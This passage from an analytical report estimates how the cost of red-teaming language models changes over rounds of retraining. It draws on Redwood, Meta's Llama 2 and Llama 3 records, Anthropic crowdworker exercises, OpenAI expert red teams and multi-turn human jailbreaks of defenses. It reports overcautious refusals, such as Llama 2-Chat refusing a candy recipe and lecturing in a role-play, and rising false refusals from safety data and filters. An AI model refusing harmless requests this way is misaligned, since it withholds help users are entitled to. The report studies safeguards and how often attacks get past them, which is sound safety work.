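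The first classifier learned from about 166,000 labeled examples. The team then ran three rounds of attack and retraining, each with a different source of attacks:

- contractors who wrote 1,492 examples by hand
- a language model that produced 12,514 paraphrases of successful attacks
- contractors who wrote 4,904 more with an editing tool that suggested changes

At each step, the researchers removed one ordinary example for each example they added, so that any improvement would come from the kind of data, not the amount.

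The researchers then timed contractors against all four classifiers, the original and the three retrained ones. Over 14 days, each contractor attacked a different classifier each day, in random order and without knowing which. Contractors clocked in and out, and the system clocked them out after five idle minutes. Two other contractors checked each claimed success, and a third broke ties. The researchers divided the time spent on each classifier by the number of successes, so the result includes time spent on failed attempts. A smaller experiment repeated the comparison without the editing tool.

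| Average minutes per failure (95% interval) | Original classifier | After three rounds | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the editing tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) | 2 times |
| Without it | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) | 2.2 times (1.5–3.5) |

Since every contractor practiced on every classifier in random order, their improving skills should have affected all four about equally. The doubling is therefore the cleanest estimate of how retraining alone affects search time. But it covers three rounds together, and the interval for the version without the tool is wide.

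Redwood hired its labelers through a third party and had no figures for their hourly pay. At the invented $25 an hour from the first section, finding a failure with the tool would cost $5.42 at first and $10.83 after the three rounds, not counting pay for the people who check it. Without the tool, the cost would rise from $8.33 to $18.33.

The tool cut the time per failure by about a third on the original classifier and by about 40% on the final one. If Redwood had introduced it between rounds, as a working red team might well do, its records would have shown the time per failure rising by only 30%, from 20 minutes to 26, even though the classifier had become about twice as hard to attack.

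Such controls also cost money. The contractors spent about equal time on each of the four classifiers, so roughly three-quarters of their hours went to versions Redwood had already replaced.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried the new attacks on the old classifiers. Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of the remaining failures had been there from the start and were not created by retraining.

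The failures that contractors found also became less serious. One researcher rated ten examples per classifier without knowing which classifier each had beaten, and the examples that beat later classifiers tended to describe vaguer or merely implied injuries. If Redwood had counted only severe failures, the time needed to find one would probably have more than doubled. The researchers also attacked the classifiers themselves, using different methods, and found more blatant failures, including direct injuries. Contractors with that tool took 26 minutes per failure, but someone with a better idea might need much less.

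Finding failures took longer, but the classifiers showed no visible improvement on ordinary text. Redwood sampled about 100,000 new continuations, of which 2,447 were injurious, and each of the four classifiers missed two or three of those. The original classifier was already so accurate that random sampling couldn't distinguish it from its successors. The Peking team, by contrast, found a sharp improvement on its evaluation prompts but didn't time the search for new failures.

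### What twenty rounds did for accuracy

The extra time is easier to accept if the later rounds produce a better model. Wallace's team tested this with about 1,000 statements that they and five other researchers wrote by hand, without aiming them at any model. People answered 93.2% correctly. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against its own successive versions answered 84.4% correctly and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on statements from the group that didn't attack a model.

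The benefit appeared only after the first four rounds, during which ordinary statements produced the most accurate model. Statements aimed at the model cost about twice as much each as ordinary ones, because crowdworkers took longer to write and check them. Checkers also rejected more of them, about 37% of those aimed at the retrained model compared with 30% of the ordinary ones. Wallace and colleagues consider the extra cost worthwhile because accuracy gains from ordinary statements soon leveled off.

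Even so, after 20 rounds and about 700 training examples per passage, the model was still wrong about one time in six on passages it had seen throughout. The researchers stopped there because accuracy was leveling off for the adversarial data as well. The improvement also didn't carry over to two public test sets with other passages, where the retrained models did about as well as the original model. This looks more like the narrow fixes raised as a concern in the previous section than like training that generalizes. A chat model trained only on attacks in a handful of risk areas might likewise remain easy to attack in other areas.

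### Instructions as a hidden variable

Researchers have since automated much of red teaming. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that 190 used automated attackers and 38 relied on people. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to several hundred words. Some named a specific risk, while others only asked testers to make the model behave badly. Some left testers to decide what counted as harm instead of defining it in detail.

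To see how much this matters, the team took five sets of instructions that organizations had written for human testers, including Anthropic's from 2022, and produced 45 versions that differed in which risk they named and how precisely. They gave each version to the same software attacker, with the same settings, and had it attack five openly available models. Another model judged whether each of the 20,812 attacks had succeeded.

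| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| With examples of what to look for | 21.7% | 4.6 |
| Without examples | 14.4% | 6.9 |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% | 6.6 |
| Without a definition | 18.7% | 5.3 |
| Short | 18.0% | 5.6 |
| Medium length | 14.9% | 6.7 |
| Long | 19.2% | 5.2 |

Leaving out the examples raised the effort per success by half. That is less than the doubling that retraining caused at Redwood, but more than enough to hide or be mistaken for the change between two later rounds, which can be very small. The wording mattered more in some combinations. Against the best-defended of the five models, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general and about 5% when they named a narrower kind. The attacker would therefore need about seven attempts per success in the first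 case and nearly 20 in the second.

Two of these effects are less certain than they appear in the table. Whether the instructions included examples or definitions was fixed for each of the five original sets, so some other difference between the sets could be responsible. Both effects still appeared in a statistical model that accounted for differences between the sets, and in a second experiment with a stronger attacker. A bigger problem is that no people took part. The simulations leave out boredom, skimming of long instructions and worries about pay, and Feffer and colleagues say they are no substitute for research with human testers.

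If people respond similarly, several of the earlier results should be reexamined. Vidgen's team updated its guidelines after every round because annotators asked for more detail. In round 2 it also gave annotators a list of weaknesses to try, with examples, and in the next two rounds it sent them to real hate sites for inspiration. The simulated evidence suggests that more definitions would make failures harder to find and more examples would make them easier to find, so the combined changes could have had either effect. This concern applies less to Wallace and Ziegler, because their testers attacked the different models under the same instructions.

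### From classifiers to chat models

Attacking a classifier is easier to measure than attacking a chat model. A classifier gives one verdict on each text, and most of these experiments showed the attacker that verdict within seconds. A chat model produces an answer that may differ the next time, and someone has to judge it against written guidelines. Nie and colleagues were unsure how their method would work with models that generate text, and Dinan's team left that question to future research.

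Redwood's setup is the closest to a chat product because its classifier checked a text generator's output before it reached the reader. If a developer screens a chat model's answers with a similar filter, the doubling in search time is fairly direct evidence of what retraining the filter can do. It is weaker evidence of what retraining the chat model can do, because that may fix far more or far fewer failures than the testers found.

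The classifiers were also small by later standards. Redwood's had 304 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and Ziegler and colleagues thought many of its failures occurred because it could not understand text well enough. They expected larger models to perform much better but researchers to remain in much the same situation, because even the best models of the time misunderstood things that people grasp easily. A modern chat model should misunderstand less, so more of its failures may come from requests that it interprets correctly and answers anyway. These experiments offer little guidance on how quickly retraining removes such failures.

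The direction of the trend seems likely to carry over to other models, but its size doesn't. Three experiments with reasonable controls found that retraining made a model harder for people to fool, and violations per person-hour also fell for Llama 2, a chat model. However, the doubling over three rounds in the time needed to find a failure was measured on a small classifier that judged fan fiction.

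Dinan's experiment also produced a result relevant to chat models. The average score fell from 4.56 out of five in round 1 to 2.56 in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3. The team then kept the latest classifier but asked workers to continue a conversation between two people instead of writing a single message, and the average score rose to 2.89. Workers could now write messages that were offensive only as replies to what the other person had said.

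The same team's count of individual messages suggests an even bigger reversal, with 76.8% getting past both classifiers. That is inconsistent with the average score of 2.89. With two tries per point, a 76.8% success rate should produce an average of about 4.7 points, while a score of 2.89 corresponds to a success rate of about 35%. The same calculation closely reproduces the scores for the first three rounds, so the discrepancy is confined to the conversation task. Even at 35%, workers would need about three messages per success, down from five or six in round 3, even though the team had since retrained the classifier on that round's messages. Because chat models routinely face conversations, a red team that tests only single prompts will probably overestimate the effort needed to find a failure.

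## Meta's records from Llama 2 to Llama 3

While developing Llama 2-Chat, released in 2023, Meta had a red team of more than 350 people attack new internal versions over several months. It published how quickly they found failures at the start and at the end, and the size of every weekly batch of comparisons it bought. For Llama 3, released in 2024, it published much less of either kind of data.

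### Time per violating prompt

Touvron and colleagues define γ as the average number of prompts per person per hour that trigger a violating response during red teaming. They call γ the model's robustness, although a lower γ means a more robust model. For the smallest Llama 2-Chat model, with 7 billion parameters, γ fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over "several red teaming iterations and model refinements." Dividing 60 minutes by γ gives the average time a person takes to find a violating prompt.

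| 7B model | First γ | Last γ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating prompts per person-hour | 1.8 | 0.45 | Down 75% |
| Time per violating prompt | 33 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 4 times |
| Testers' pay per violating prompt, at an invented $25 an hour | $13.89 | $55.56 | 4 times |

The rise is twice what Redwood measured over three rounds, and about the same as the rise in attempts per success for Dinan's offensive messages. Meta's figure comes from a chat model, unlike the other two. But Redwood had the same contractors attack old and new versions in random order, while Meta appears to have timed each version only when it was new, so anything else that changed between exercises also affects γ.

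Meta doesn't say how many refinements "several" means. If there were two between the first and last measurements, search time doubled with each one on average. If there were five, it rose by about 32% each time, which would suggest a much smaller increase in the next round.

The fourfold rise also has no error margin, because Meta didn't publish the hours or the number of violating prompts behind it. If each exercise took 100 person-hours, testers would have found 180 violating prompts in the first and 45 in the last. Assuming finds arrive independently, the true rise would then lie between 2.9-fold and 5.5-fold. With 20 person-hours each, they would have found 36 and 9, and the range would widen to between 1.9-fold and 8.3-fold. Even the wider range stays above 1, so luck is a less likely explanation than a change in the testers or their task.

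Meta doesn't say whether the same people took part each time. It split them into subteams that each focused on one kind of harm or one style of attack, so a final exercise with more beginners, or with more subteams on well-defended topics, would have lowered γ even if the model hadn't changed. Topics do seem to matter, since in Meta's later safety evaluation Llama 2-Chat broke the guidelines relatively more often on unqualified advice than on crime or hate. Participants also rated each conversation for risk area and severity afterward, and Meta doesn't say whether γ includes that time.

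The figures for the 7B model may not apply to the larger ones. Meta trained its smaller chat models partly on the 70B model's best-scoring answers, so some of the 7B model's improvement came from work on the 70B model. Meta also postponed the release of a 34B model because it hadn't had time to red-team that model sufficiently, so it apparently did not think testing the other sizes was enough.

Finally, γ counts every violating prompt, including near-copies. In the depletion model, it measures how often testers hit any failure, so a 75% fall means the remaining failures were together a quarter as easy to hit. The time to find the next distinct failure must be at least 2 hours 13 minutes and could be much longer, depending on how often testers repeated themselves.

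### How well the fixes held

Meta also tested each new candidate version on the prompts that had drawn violating responses in earlier exercises. On average, the new version handled 90% of them safely.

That figure probably overstates how much the retraining helped. Meta trained on data from the exercises, so a new version may have been trained on many of the prompts later used to test it. Answers also vary between runs, so a prompt that draws a harmful answer half the time would look fixed half the time if Meta replayed it once on the unchanged old version. Meta could have measured the effect of this variation by replaying the prompts on the old version too, but it reports no such baseline.

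The 90% is also hard to reconcile with γ unless most of the failures in each round were new. Suppose that, without any retraining, a share *C* of the violating prompts in the next round would repeat failures testers had already found. Retraining stops 90% of those and leaves the rest alone, so γ falls to

1 − 0.9 × *C*

of its previous value. If testers had already found everything, *C* would be 1 and γ would fall tenfold at each refinement, from 1.8 to 0.18 after the first. In fact it fell only fourfold over all of them. Solving for *C* gives the following, depending on how many refinements Meta made:

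| Refinements between the first and last γ | Rise in search time at each | Share of the next round's violations that earlier finds would explain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 times | 56% |
| 3 | 1.6 times | 41% |
| 4 | 1.4 times | 33% |
| 5 | 1.3 times | 27% |

With three or more refinements, testers had found less than half of the failures they would eventually find. This fits Touvron and colleagues' description of safety as "inherently a long-tail problem," in which the difficulty comes from a small number of very specific cases.

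As in the depletion model, the shares would be lower if fixes generalize and higher if testers improve. The 90% figure is also an average over new versions, and Meta doesn't tie it to the 7B model.

Replaying old prompts is cheap because it takes no attack time. At a hypothetical $1 per label, replaying 100 prompts costs $100, or $10 per failure if 10 still work. A new violating prompt costs $55.56 in testers' pay at the last γ, before labeling. But the replayed failures are already known, so a team that counts them with the new ones will report a lower cost per failure without having learned about any new weakness.

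### The weekly batches

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches. As the batches grew, annotators also had to read more text for each comparison. The last column below multiplies the number of comparisons by the average conversation length in tokens (words or pieces of words), counting only one of the two answers.

| Batch | Comparisons | Average tokens per conversation | Total tokens |
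|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 547 | 3 million |
| 4 | 36,206 | 653 | 24 million |
| 7 | 84,388 | 662 | 56 million |
| 10 | 136,729 | 724 | 99 million |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,008 | 251 million |

The number of comparisons grew 45-fold and the amount of text 83-fold. Meta says it collected more conversations with several turns to make the data more complex, but the average number of turns was 4.4 in the first batch and 4.3 in the last. Much of the extra text per comparison came from longer answers, which grew from 159 tokens to 259. If annotators were paid by time, each comparison probably cost more at the end than at the start, though practice would have offset some of the increase.

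These records don't show how many labels it took to fix a failure. The batches grew because Meta had more annotators and they worked faster, so batch size mostly reflects how much labor was available. When Meta trained reward models of several sizes on increasing amounts of the weekly data, accuracy was still rising when the data ran out. Meta took this as a sign that more annotation would help.

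Meta also doesn't say how much of each batch was for safety. The closest figure comes from a later experiment that used about 0.1 million safety samples and 0.9 million helpfulness samples. That total is well short of the 1.4 million comparisons, so one sample may not correspond to one comparison. Even if safety did make up a tenth of the comparisons, the published totals don't show how its volume changed over time. Safety labeling could have been a tenth of every batch, rising from about 560 comparisons in the first week to 25,000 in the last, or it could have been flat at 10,000 comparisons in each of the last ten weeks.

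Meta also had annotators write model answers by hand at first, but ended this work after 27,540 examples. It compared 180 of them with answers from the model trained on them and was surprised to find that the model's answers were often as good. For safety, it gathered only a few thousand handwritten answers before switching entirely to comparisons, partly because the model's safe answers were often more detailed than those an average annotator wrote. Label counts that span such a switch combine tasks that take very different amounts of time.

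### What the safety comparisons bought

Meta's safety comparisons fall into three groups, and its safety reward model learned much more from one than from the other two. The table shows how often the finished reward model matched the human choice on test pairs from each group. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Answers in the pair | Share of safety comparisons | Agreement with the human choice |
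|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, other unsafe | 18% | 94.3% |
| Both safe | 47% | 56.9% |
| Both unsafe | 35% | 59.9% |

On 82% of its safety comparisons, Meta paid for a ranking that its reward model could reproduce only slightly better than chance. At $1 a label, each pair with a clear contrast cost $5.56. The other pairs were still useful because the reward model also learned from their safe-or-unsafe labels. But the ranking was worth little when both answers were safe, and retraining should make such pairs more common.

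Meta published only one split for the whole project, which doesn't show whether safe pairs became more common. It did have the data to show this, because it checked that a new version hadn't got worse by sampling answers from both the new and the previous version in the next annotation batch, a comparison it describes as "for free." The same annotators were therefore prompting two versions at once, much as Redwood's contractors did. Comparing the share of unsafe answers from each version would have measured the effect of retraining without the changes in staff and scope that affect γ.

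The split and γ seem inconsistent. At least one answer was unsafe in 53% of the safety comparisons. At the last γ of 0.45 violating prompts an hour, an annotator with that success rate would finish fewer than one comparison an hour, which seems far too slow for writing a prompt and choosing between two answers. Most likely, the 53% is an average that includes the weak early models, while the last γ describes a late one. Each comparison also gave the annotator two chances to find a failure, since the answers came from two variants of the model. Dividing Meta's safety labels by its violating answers would therefore greatly underestimate the number of labels needed per violating answer in a late round.

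Judging whether a single answer broke the guidelines remained fairly easy. In Meta's final safety evaluation, three annotators rated each answer to about 2,000 adversarial prompts, and the majority rating was used. The annotators' agreement on Llama 2-Chat's answers averaged 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower for models that failed often. In Vidgen's hate speech rounds, by contrast, annotators agreed less as the classifier improved.

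The evaluation also shows how expensive it is to look for failures with a fixed list of prompts. Llama 2-Chat's 34B model broke the guidelines on roughly 4% of prompts, or about 80, and finding them took about 6,000 judgments. That is 75 judgments per violation, or $75 at $1 each, compared with $55.56 of testers' time per violating prompt at the last γ. Meta ran the evaluation to compare models, not to find failures, but a developer who relies on fixed prompts to find them will pay more for each one as the model improves.

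### More safety data and more false refusals

To measure the effect of adding safety labels, Meta trained six variants of Llama 2 on the same set of about 0.9 million helpfulness samples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the roughly 0.1 million safety samples. Meta then used its two reward models to score each variant's answers to its safety and helpfulness test prompts.

As the safety data grew, the average safety score rose substantially and the very unsafe answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same. Touvron and colleagues suspect this was because they already had plenty of helpfulness data, so a developer with less might not get the same result.

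Like the Peking team's evaluation, the test used fixed prompts and didn't measure search time. Meta had also trained the safety scorer on its own annotators' choices, so the scorer would miss any kind of harm they overlooked. Nobody attacked the six variants to see how long a new failure took to find, although doing so would have directly measured the effect of 1,000 or 50,000 extra labels.

The variants also started to refuse harmless requests. Meta trained a classifier to recognize refusals and ran it on the helpfulness prompts and on 210 borderline prompts, which sound dangerous but aren't. One was a request for a Christmas crack recipe. Christmas crack is a kind of candy, but Llama 2-Chat refused on the grounds that crack is an illegal drug.

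| Prompts | False refusals, lowest | False refusals, highest |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness test set | 0.006% (1 prompt) | 0.05% (8 prompts) |
| Borderline set (210 prompts) | 15% (about 32) | 27% (about 57) |

The false refusal rate barely rose for ordinary requests but nearly doubled, to 27%, on the borderline set. The size of the borderline increase is uncertain because the set has only 210 prompts. Meta also chose these prompts to be difficult, so the 27% doesn't measure how often real users would meet a false refusal.

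Two of Meta's examples show why the average helpfulness score can stay flat while particular answers get worse. In one, a user wanted spicy jokes for a comedy roast. In the other, the model had to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and answer an invitation to go for a slice. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Safety data used | Roast: safety | Roast: helpfulness | Pizza: safety | Pizza: helpfulness |
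|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 25% | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.04 |

For the roast, the first quarter of the safety data produced nearly all the gain in safety, and the rest only made the answer less useful. For the pizza invitation, the last half of the data turned a good answer into a lecture about respecting other people's opinions. Meta picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so they aren't typical, but they show that the same labels can be worth buying for one kind of prompt and harmful for another.

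The growth in false refusals seems to depend on the wording of the training answers as well as their number. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports an experiment in which the safety training set for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from the Llama 3 family, grew from 256 examples to 2,048. When the example answers contained only a statement of refusal, the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that the model answered fell from 48% to 16% on one test and from 44% to 20% on another. The share of harmful requests it answered fell only from 3% to 1% on one set and from 2% to zero on another.

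When the example answers gave only the reason for refusing, the model still answered 60% to 75% of the harmless prompts with up to 1,024 examples. It was slightly less safe and answered between 1% and 6% of harmful requests. When the examples gave both a refusal and a reason, the model did little better on harmless prompts than with plain refusals at 512 examples, and worse at 256. The harmful requests came from fixed test sets, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would respond to a determined attacker. But they suggest that a developer who sees false refusals rising should check what the labels contain before deciding that it has bought too many.

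False refusals could also explain some of the fourfold rise in search time, because a model that refuses more of everything is harder to break and γ counts only violations. Meta says that the model with more safety training answered some questions more conservatively, but it doesn't give false-refusal rates for the versions with γ values of 1.8 and 0.45. Reporting γ and the false-refusal rate together for each version would show how much of a longer search was due to false refusals.

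### Llama 3 without counts

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, which Meta took through six rounds of new comparisons, new written examples and retraining. The comparisons were 82% general English, 7% coding, 6% reasoning and tools, and 5% other languages. The paper doesn't give the total number of comparisons or a separate figure for safety. Its breakdown of written examples covers only what Meta calls its helpfulness mix.

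For Llama 3, Meta added adversarial and borderline examples to its comparisons and ran many experiments to find the best ratio between them and the helpfulness data, but it published neither the ratio nor the number of examples. Readers therefore can't calculate from the two papers how much Meta's safety labeling grew between Llama 2 and Llama 3. Even a total for all comparisons wouldn't be enough, because the share that went to safety could have risen or fallen.

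Meta's account suggests that each useful label became more expensive. For Llama 3, after choosing between two answers, annotators could also improve the better one by editing it or giving the model feedback, which takes longer than choosing. Meta also discarded close pairs, training only on those in which annotators called the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better." In Llama 2's weekly batches, close pairs became more common as the model improved. If every label cost $1 and close pairs rose from 30% to 60% of labels, the cost of a usable label would rise from $1.43 to $2.50.

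The amount annotators read per comparison seems to have leveled off. Conversations in Llama 3's comparisons averaged 1,042 tokens, 30% more than Llama 2's overall average but only 3% more than the average in Llama 2's last weekly batch.

Supporting more languages also added work. Meta found that safety training in English didn't easily carry over to other languages, so it had to collect safety data in each one. Its internal safety tests contained more than 4,000 prompts for each language or ability. Meta reports results for eight languages, so checking one version on all of them would require judging answers to at least 32,000 prompts, if each language had a full set. The 8B model also needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70B model to become comparably safe, which is another reason not to extend the 7B model's γ to larger models.

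Meta concluded that the quality of safety data mattered more than its quantity. Labels from its vendors contained errors and inconsistencies, particularly where the policy was subtle, so Meta built AI-assisted tools to check them. It also collected borderline prompts with helpful answers to teach the models when not to refuse, and used more of them in the more challenging risk areas. Software generated some of the adversarial examples. Meta didn't publish a count, and one that mixed human, corrected and generated labels wouldn't be comparable with Llama 2's.

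### Red teaming Llama 3

Meta ran recurring red-teaming exercises on Llama 3, with experts in cybersecurity, attacks on machine learning, and content in particular regions and languages. It reports that several methods of attacking the model in English conversations kept working across successive versions, particularly in combination, and that some attacks on the model's use of tools succeeded in many early versions. It reports neither hours nor γ.

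The persistent ones don't fit the depletion model and suggest narrow fixes of the kind discussed earlier. A tester who knows a method that still works can keep producing violating prompts at a steady rate, so γ would stay fairly high even after the team stopped learning anything new. A count of distinct failures would show that the team had stopped learning, if it counted by method rather than by prompt.

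Meta also released Llama Guard 3, a separate filter that checks prompts, answers or both. On English safety tests with the 405B model, it had the following effects:

| Filter checks | Change in violations | Change in false refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | −76% | +95% |
| Answers only | −75% | +25% |
| Both | −86% | +102% |

Checking only the answers removed almost as many violations as checking only the prompts, with about a quarter of the increase in false refusals. Adding the prompt check to the answer check cut violations by another 11 percentage points but raised the increase in false refusals from 25% to 102%. The effects were smaller in other languages. With both checks on, violations fell by 59% in French and 51% in Thai, while false refusals rose by 29% and 39%.

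If the filter stopped the same 86% of a red team's successful attacks, each failure would take about seven times as long to find. That is a larger change than γ underwent over all of Llama 2's red-teaming rounds, and it requires no new comparisons for the chat model. The real increase would probably be smaller, because Meta measured the 86% on a fixed set of prompts and testers would look for ways around the filter. If a developer adds such a filter between rounds and has its red team attack the whole product, each failure will take much longer to find even if the chat model hasn't changed.

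## Staffing and pay: from crowdworkers to domain experts

Meta's γ is based on hours, but the cost of an hour of red teaming can vary widely depending on who does it. In 2022 Anthropic paid crowdworkers at or slightly above California's minimum wage. By 2025 OpenAI was using testers with PhDs relevant to biosafety. If a developer moves to more expensive testers while failures also take longer to find, the cost per failure rises faster than the hours per failure.

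### What a crowdworker's success cost

Ganguli and colleagues recruited 307 of their 324 workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, two online marketplaces for freelance work. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per attack. They could finish at least two sets an hour, so they earned at least $15 to $19 an hour, when California's minimum wage was $15. The Upwork group earned $20 an hour.

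Across all the models, workers rated about 35% of their attacks successful, which works out to $4.29 to $5.43 per success. At ten attacks an hour, a worker needed at most 17 minutes per success on average. All 38,961 attacks would have cost between $58,000 and $74,000 at the Mechanical Turk rates.

The figure of about $5 understates the cost of a confirmed failure because the attackers graded themselves. Ganguli and colleagues had three Upwork reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations. Agreement among the four raters, including the original attacker, was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to yes or no, and the three reviewers without the attacker reached 0.55 at best. If each of the three reviewers needed three minutes per conversation at $20 an hour, checking a claimed success would add $3. If they then rejected one claim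 in four, a confirmed failure would cost nearly $11.

Mechanical Turk workers also had an incentive to repeat themselves, because they earned more by finishing more sets. Some reused a template to produce many attempts with little thought. The cost per distinct failure must therefore have been higher than the cost per success, though nobody has published a count of distinct failures for this data.

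The 35% success rate also pools models that differed a lot in how well they resisted:

| Safety method | Attacks | How hard the model was to attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,152 | The baseline |
| Sample conversations showing good behavior | 21,957 | About the same as the baseline |
| Showing only the 2 least harmful of 16 answers | 3,981 | Hardest at every size |
| RLHF | 7,871 | Harder the larger the model |

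About 70% of the attacks went to models in the first two rows. If workers succeeded in 40% of those, for example, they would have succeeded in only about 24% of the attacks on the better-defended models, and each of those successes would have cost $6.40 to $8.10.

The exercise also contains something like a single round of retraining. Anthropic trained a harm-scoring model on comparisons that workers made while attacking its largest model, which had 52 billion parameters and was protected only by sample conversations. It used the scoring model to build the two stronger defenses, which workers then attacked. Judged by harm scores, the 52-billion-parameter model with RLHF was harder to break than the RLHF models with 2.7 and 13 billion. A developer that trains larger models could therefore see its costs rise more per round than Anthropic's smaller models suggest.

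The workers' own ratings, however, show no clear trend with model size. Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to do well on the same harm scores, so those scores are doubtful evidence of how safe the models are. The models that showed only the least harmful answers seemed to be safe largely because they were evasive, much like the versions of Llama 2-Chat that refused harmless requests.

### Why developers hired specialists

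Some workers asked the models for information about weapons or drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether those workers knew enough to judge the answers, so a confident but useless recipe might have counted as a success. No worker tried to get harmful computer code out of the models, although the training data included Python. When the researchers informally attacked the models, they found kinds of successful attack that were missing from the workers' data. They suggested bringing in outside organizations that specialize in particular harms.

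In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside specialists to test GPT-4, an exercise it calls "expert red teaming" in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Meta's Llama 2 red team of more than 350 people included specialists in cybersecurity, law and policy. Neither company replaced generalists entirely, and Meta's annotators wrote prompts throughout.

Outsiders are also useful because they are independent, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). In one of the paper's examples, red teaming of GPT-4o's speech feature showed that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice by accident, and OpenAI strengthened its protections before release. A crowdworker with a list of harmful topics would have had little reason to look for this problem.

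OpenAI publishes some staffing details in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its new models. The figures below come from the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and the cards for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use websites and other tools, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. A dash means OpenAI gives no figure in its description of the test. A universal jailbreak is one attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

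| Product | Testers | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (2025) | 16 people with biosafety-relevant PhDs | – | 16 of 179 submissions above the risk threshold |
| ChatGPT agent (2025) | FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial vulnerabilities |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | UK AI Security Institute, a government body | Six hours | One universal jailbreak |
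| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Four private organizations | More than a month | An unstated number of findings |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Four private organizations | – | No jailbreak that met the criteria |

Only two of the five rows list working hours, and none lists pay. In the first row, 16 testers produced 16 submissions above the threshold, an average of one each, so the testers' pay per find equals the average tester's pay for the whole campaign. If each tester worked 40 hours at $100 an hour (both figures are hypothetical), that would be $4,000 per find, about 800 times what a success cost Anthropic.

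FAR.AI's testers took about 13 hours to find each partial vulnerability, one that got past some layers of protection but not all. Their search for a complete bypass ended without success, so finding one would have taken this team more than 40 hours. By the rule of three, the average time to find a complete bypass is probably at least 13 hours.

OpenAI also paid for testing that did not look for failures and so could not add to a count of them. For ChatGPT agent, it studied whether the product would help a novice who wanted to cause biological harm. The participants were contractors with science or engineering backgrounds outside biology. After at least a day of getting used to the product, they took one-hour quizzes with and without it. The reported results cover 167 quizzes, or at least 167 hours of testing, and show no large effect on scores. Including this study in a red-teaming budget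 would raise the reported cost per failure.

The practice effect also applies to expert testers. All 16 biosafety testers had taken part in earlier tests of OpenAI's models, and the organizations that tested GPT-5.6 had worked with the company over many launches. OpenAI writes that these engagements don't start "from scratch for each new model" and that many testers build up techniques over time. That experience should reduce the hours needed to find each failure, even if each model is harder to break than the last.

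The testers also got help that a real attacker would not. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed them its safety monitor's reasoning and told them in real time how its filters had labeled each exchange. OpenAI says this let them probe weak points far more systematically than ordinary access would have. The hours per failure found in such a test are a reasonable guide to the hours a developer will need with the same help, but they underestimate what an outsider would need.

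### Hours times wage

Higher tester pay and a harder model both raise the cost per failure. In this illustration, a crowdworker earns $20 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid on Upwork in 2022, and an expert earns an assumed $100. Finding a failure takes half an hour in an early round and two hours in a later one, the same fourfold rise that the fall in Meta's γ implies.

| Testers' pay per failure (illustrative) | Half an hour per failure | Two hours per failure |
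|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker at $20 an hour | $10 | $40 |
| Expert at $100 an hour | $50 | $200 |

A developer that used crowdworkers in the early round and experts in the later one would see the cost rise twentyfold, from $10 to $200, because hours rise fourfold and wages fivefold. Only the rise in hours is related to the model, so a safety team that reported the twentyfold figure as progress would overstate that progress by a factor of five.

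Multiplying the rise in hours by the rise in wages works only if both describe the same people. If experts found failures twice as fast as crowdworkers, each failure in the later round would take one hour and cost $100, so the total rise would be tenfold. Experts would be cheaper if they needed less than 24 minutes where a crowdworker needs two hours. Meta's fourfold rise in hours came from a team that already included specialists, so applying the full fivefold wage rise to Meta would probably overstate its rise in cost.

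The jump in wages also happens only once. If experts' search time kept doubling each round, the next two rounds would cost $400 and $800 per failure, with the entire increase coming from the extra hours. Over several rounds, growth in search time therefore matters more than the wage, unless developers keep moving to scarcer specialists, as they may have to. According to OpenAI's account of the collaboration, the UK AI Security Institute's team for testing the company's biological safeguards combined expertise in attacking AI systems with expertise in biosecurity. OpenAI also did custom engineering work to give the team deeper access, another expense that the cost formula leaves out.

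### What skilled testers found after software had failed

Scale AI, which sells data labeling and red teaming, tested how much difference skilled people make. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, to attack each of four defenses built on a small Llama 3 model. Most of their testers had already red-teamed at least three leading language models before those models were released.

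One tester had up to 30 minutes to get a harmful answer to a request. If the answer was only partly harmful, a second tester started over without seeing the first one's work. A reviewer checked each claimed success. If the reviewer rejected it, the request went to a third tester and then a second reviewer. Another language model then screened the answers the reviewers approved.

On the three defenses with public code, the testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. On the fourth, Cygnet, the testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests, although its developers had reported 0% for every automated attack they tried. Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than one of the other defenses but was worse at resisting the testers. A developer whose automated attacks stop succeeding therefore can't conclude that failures have become expensive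 for people to find.

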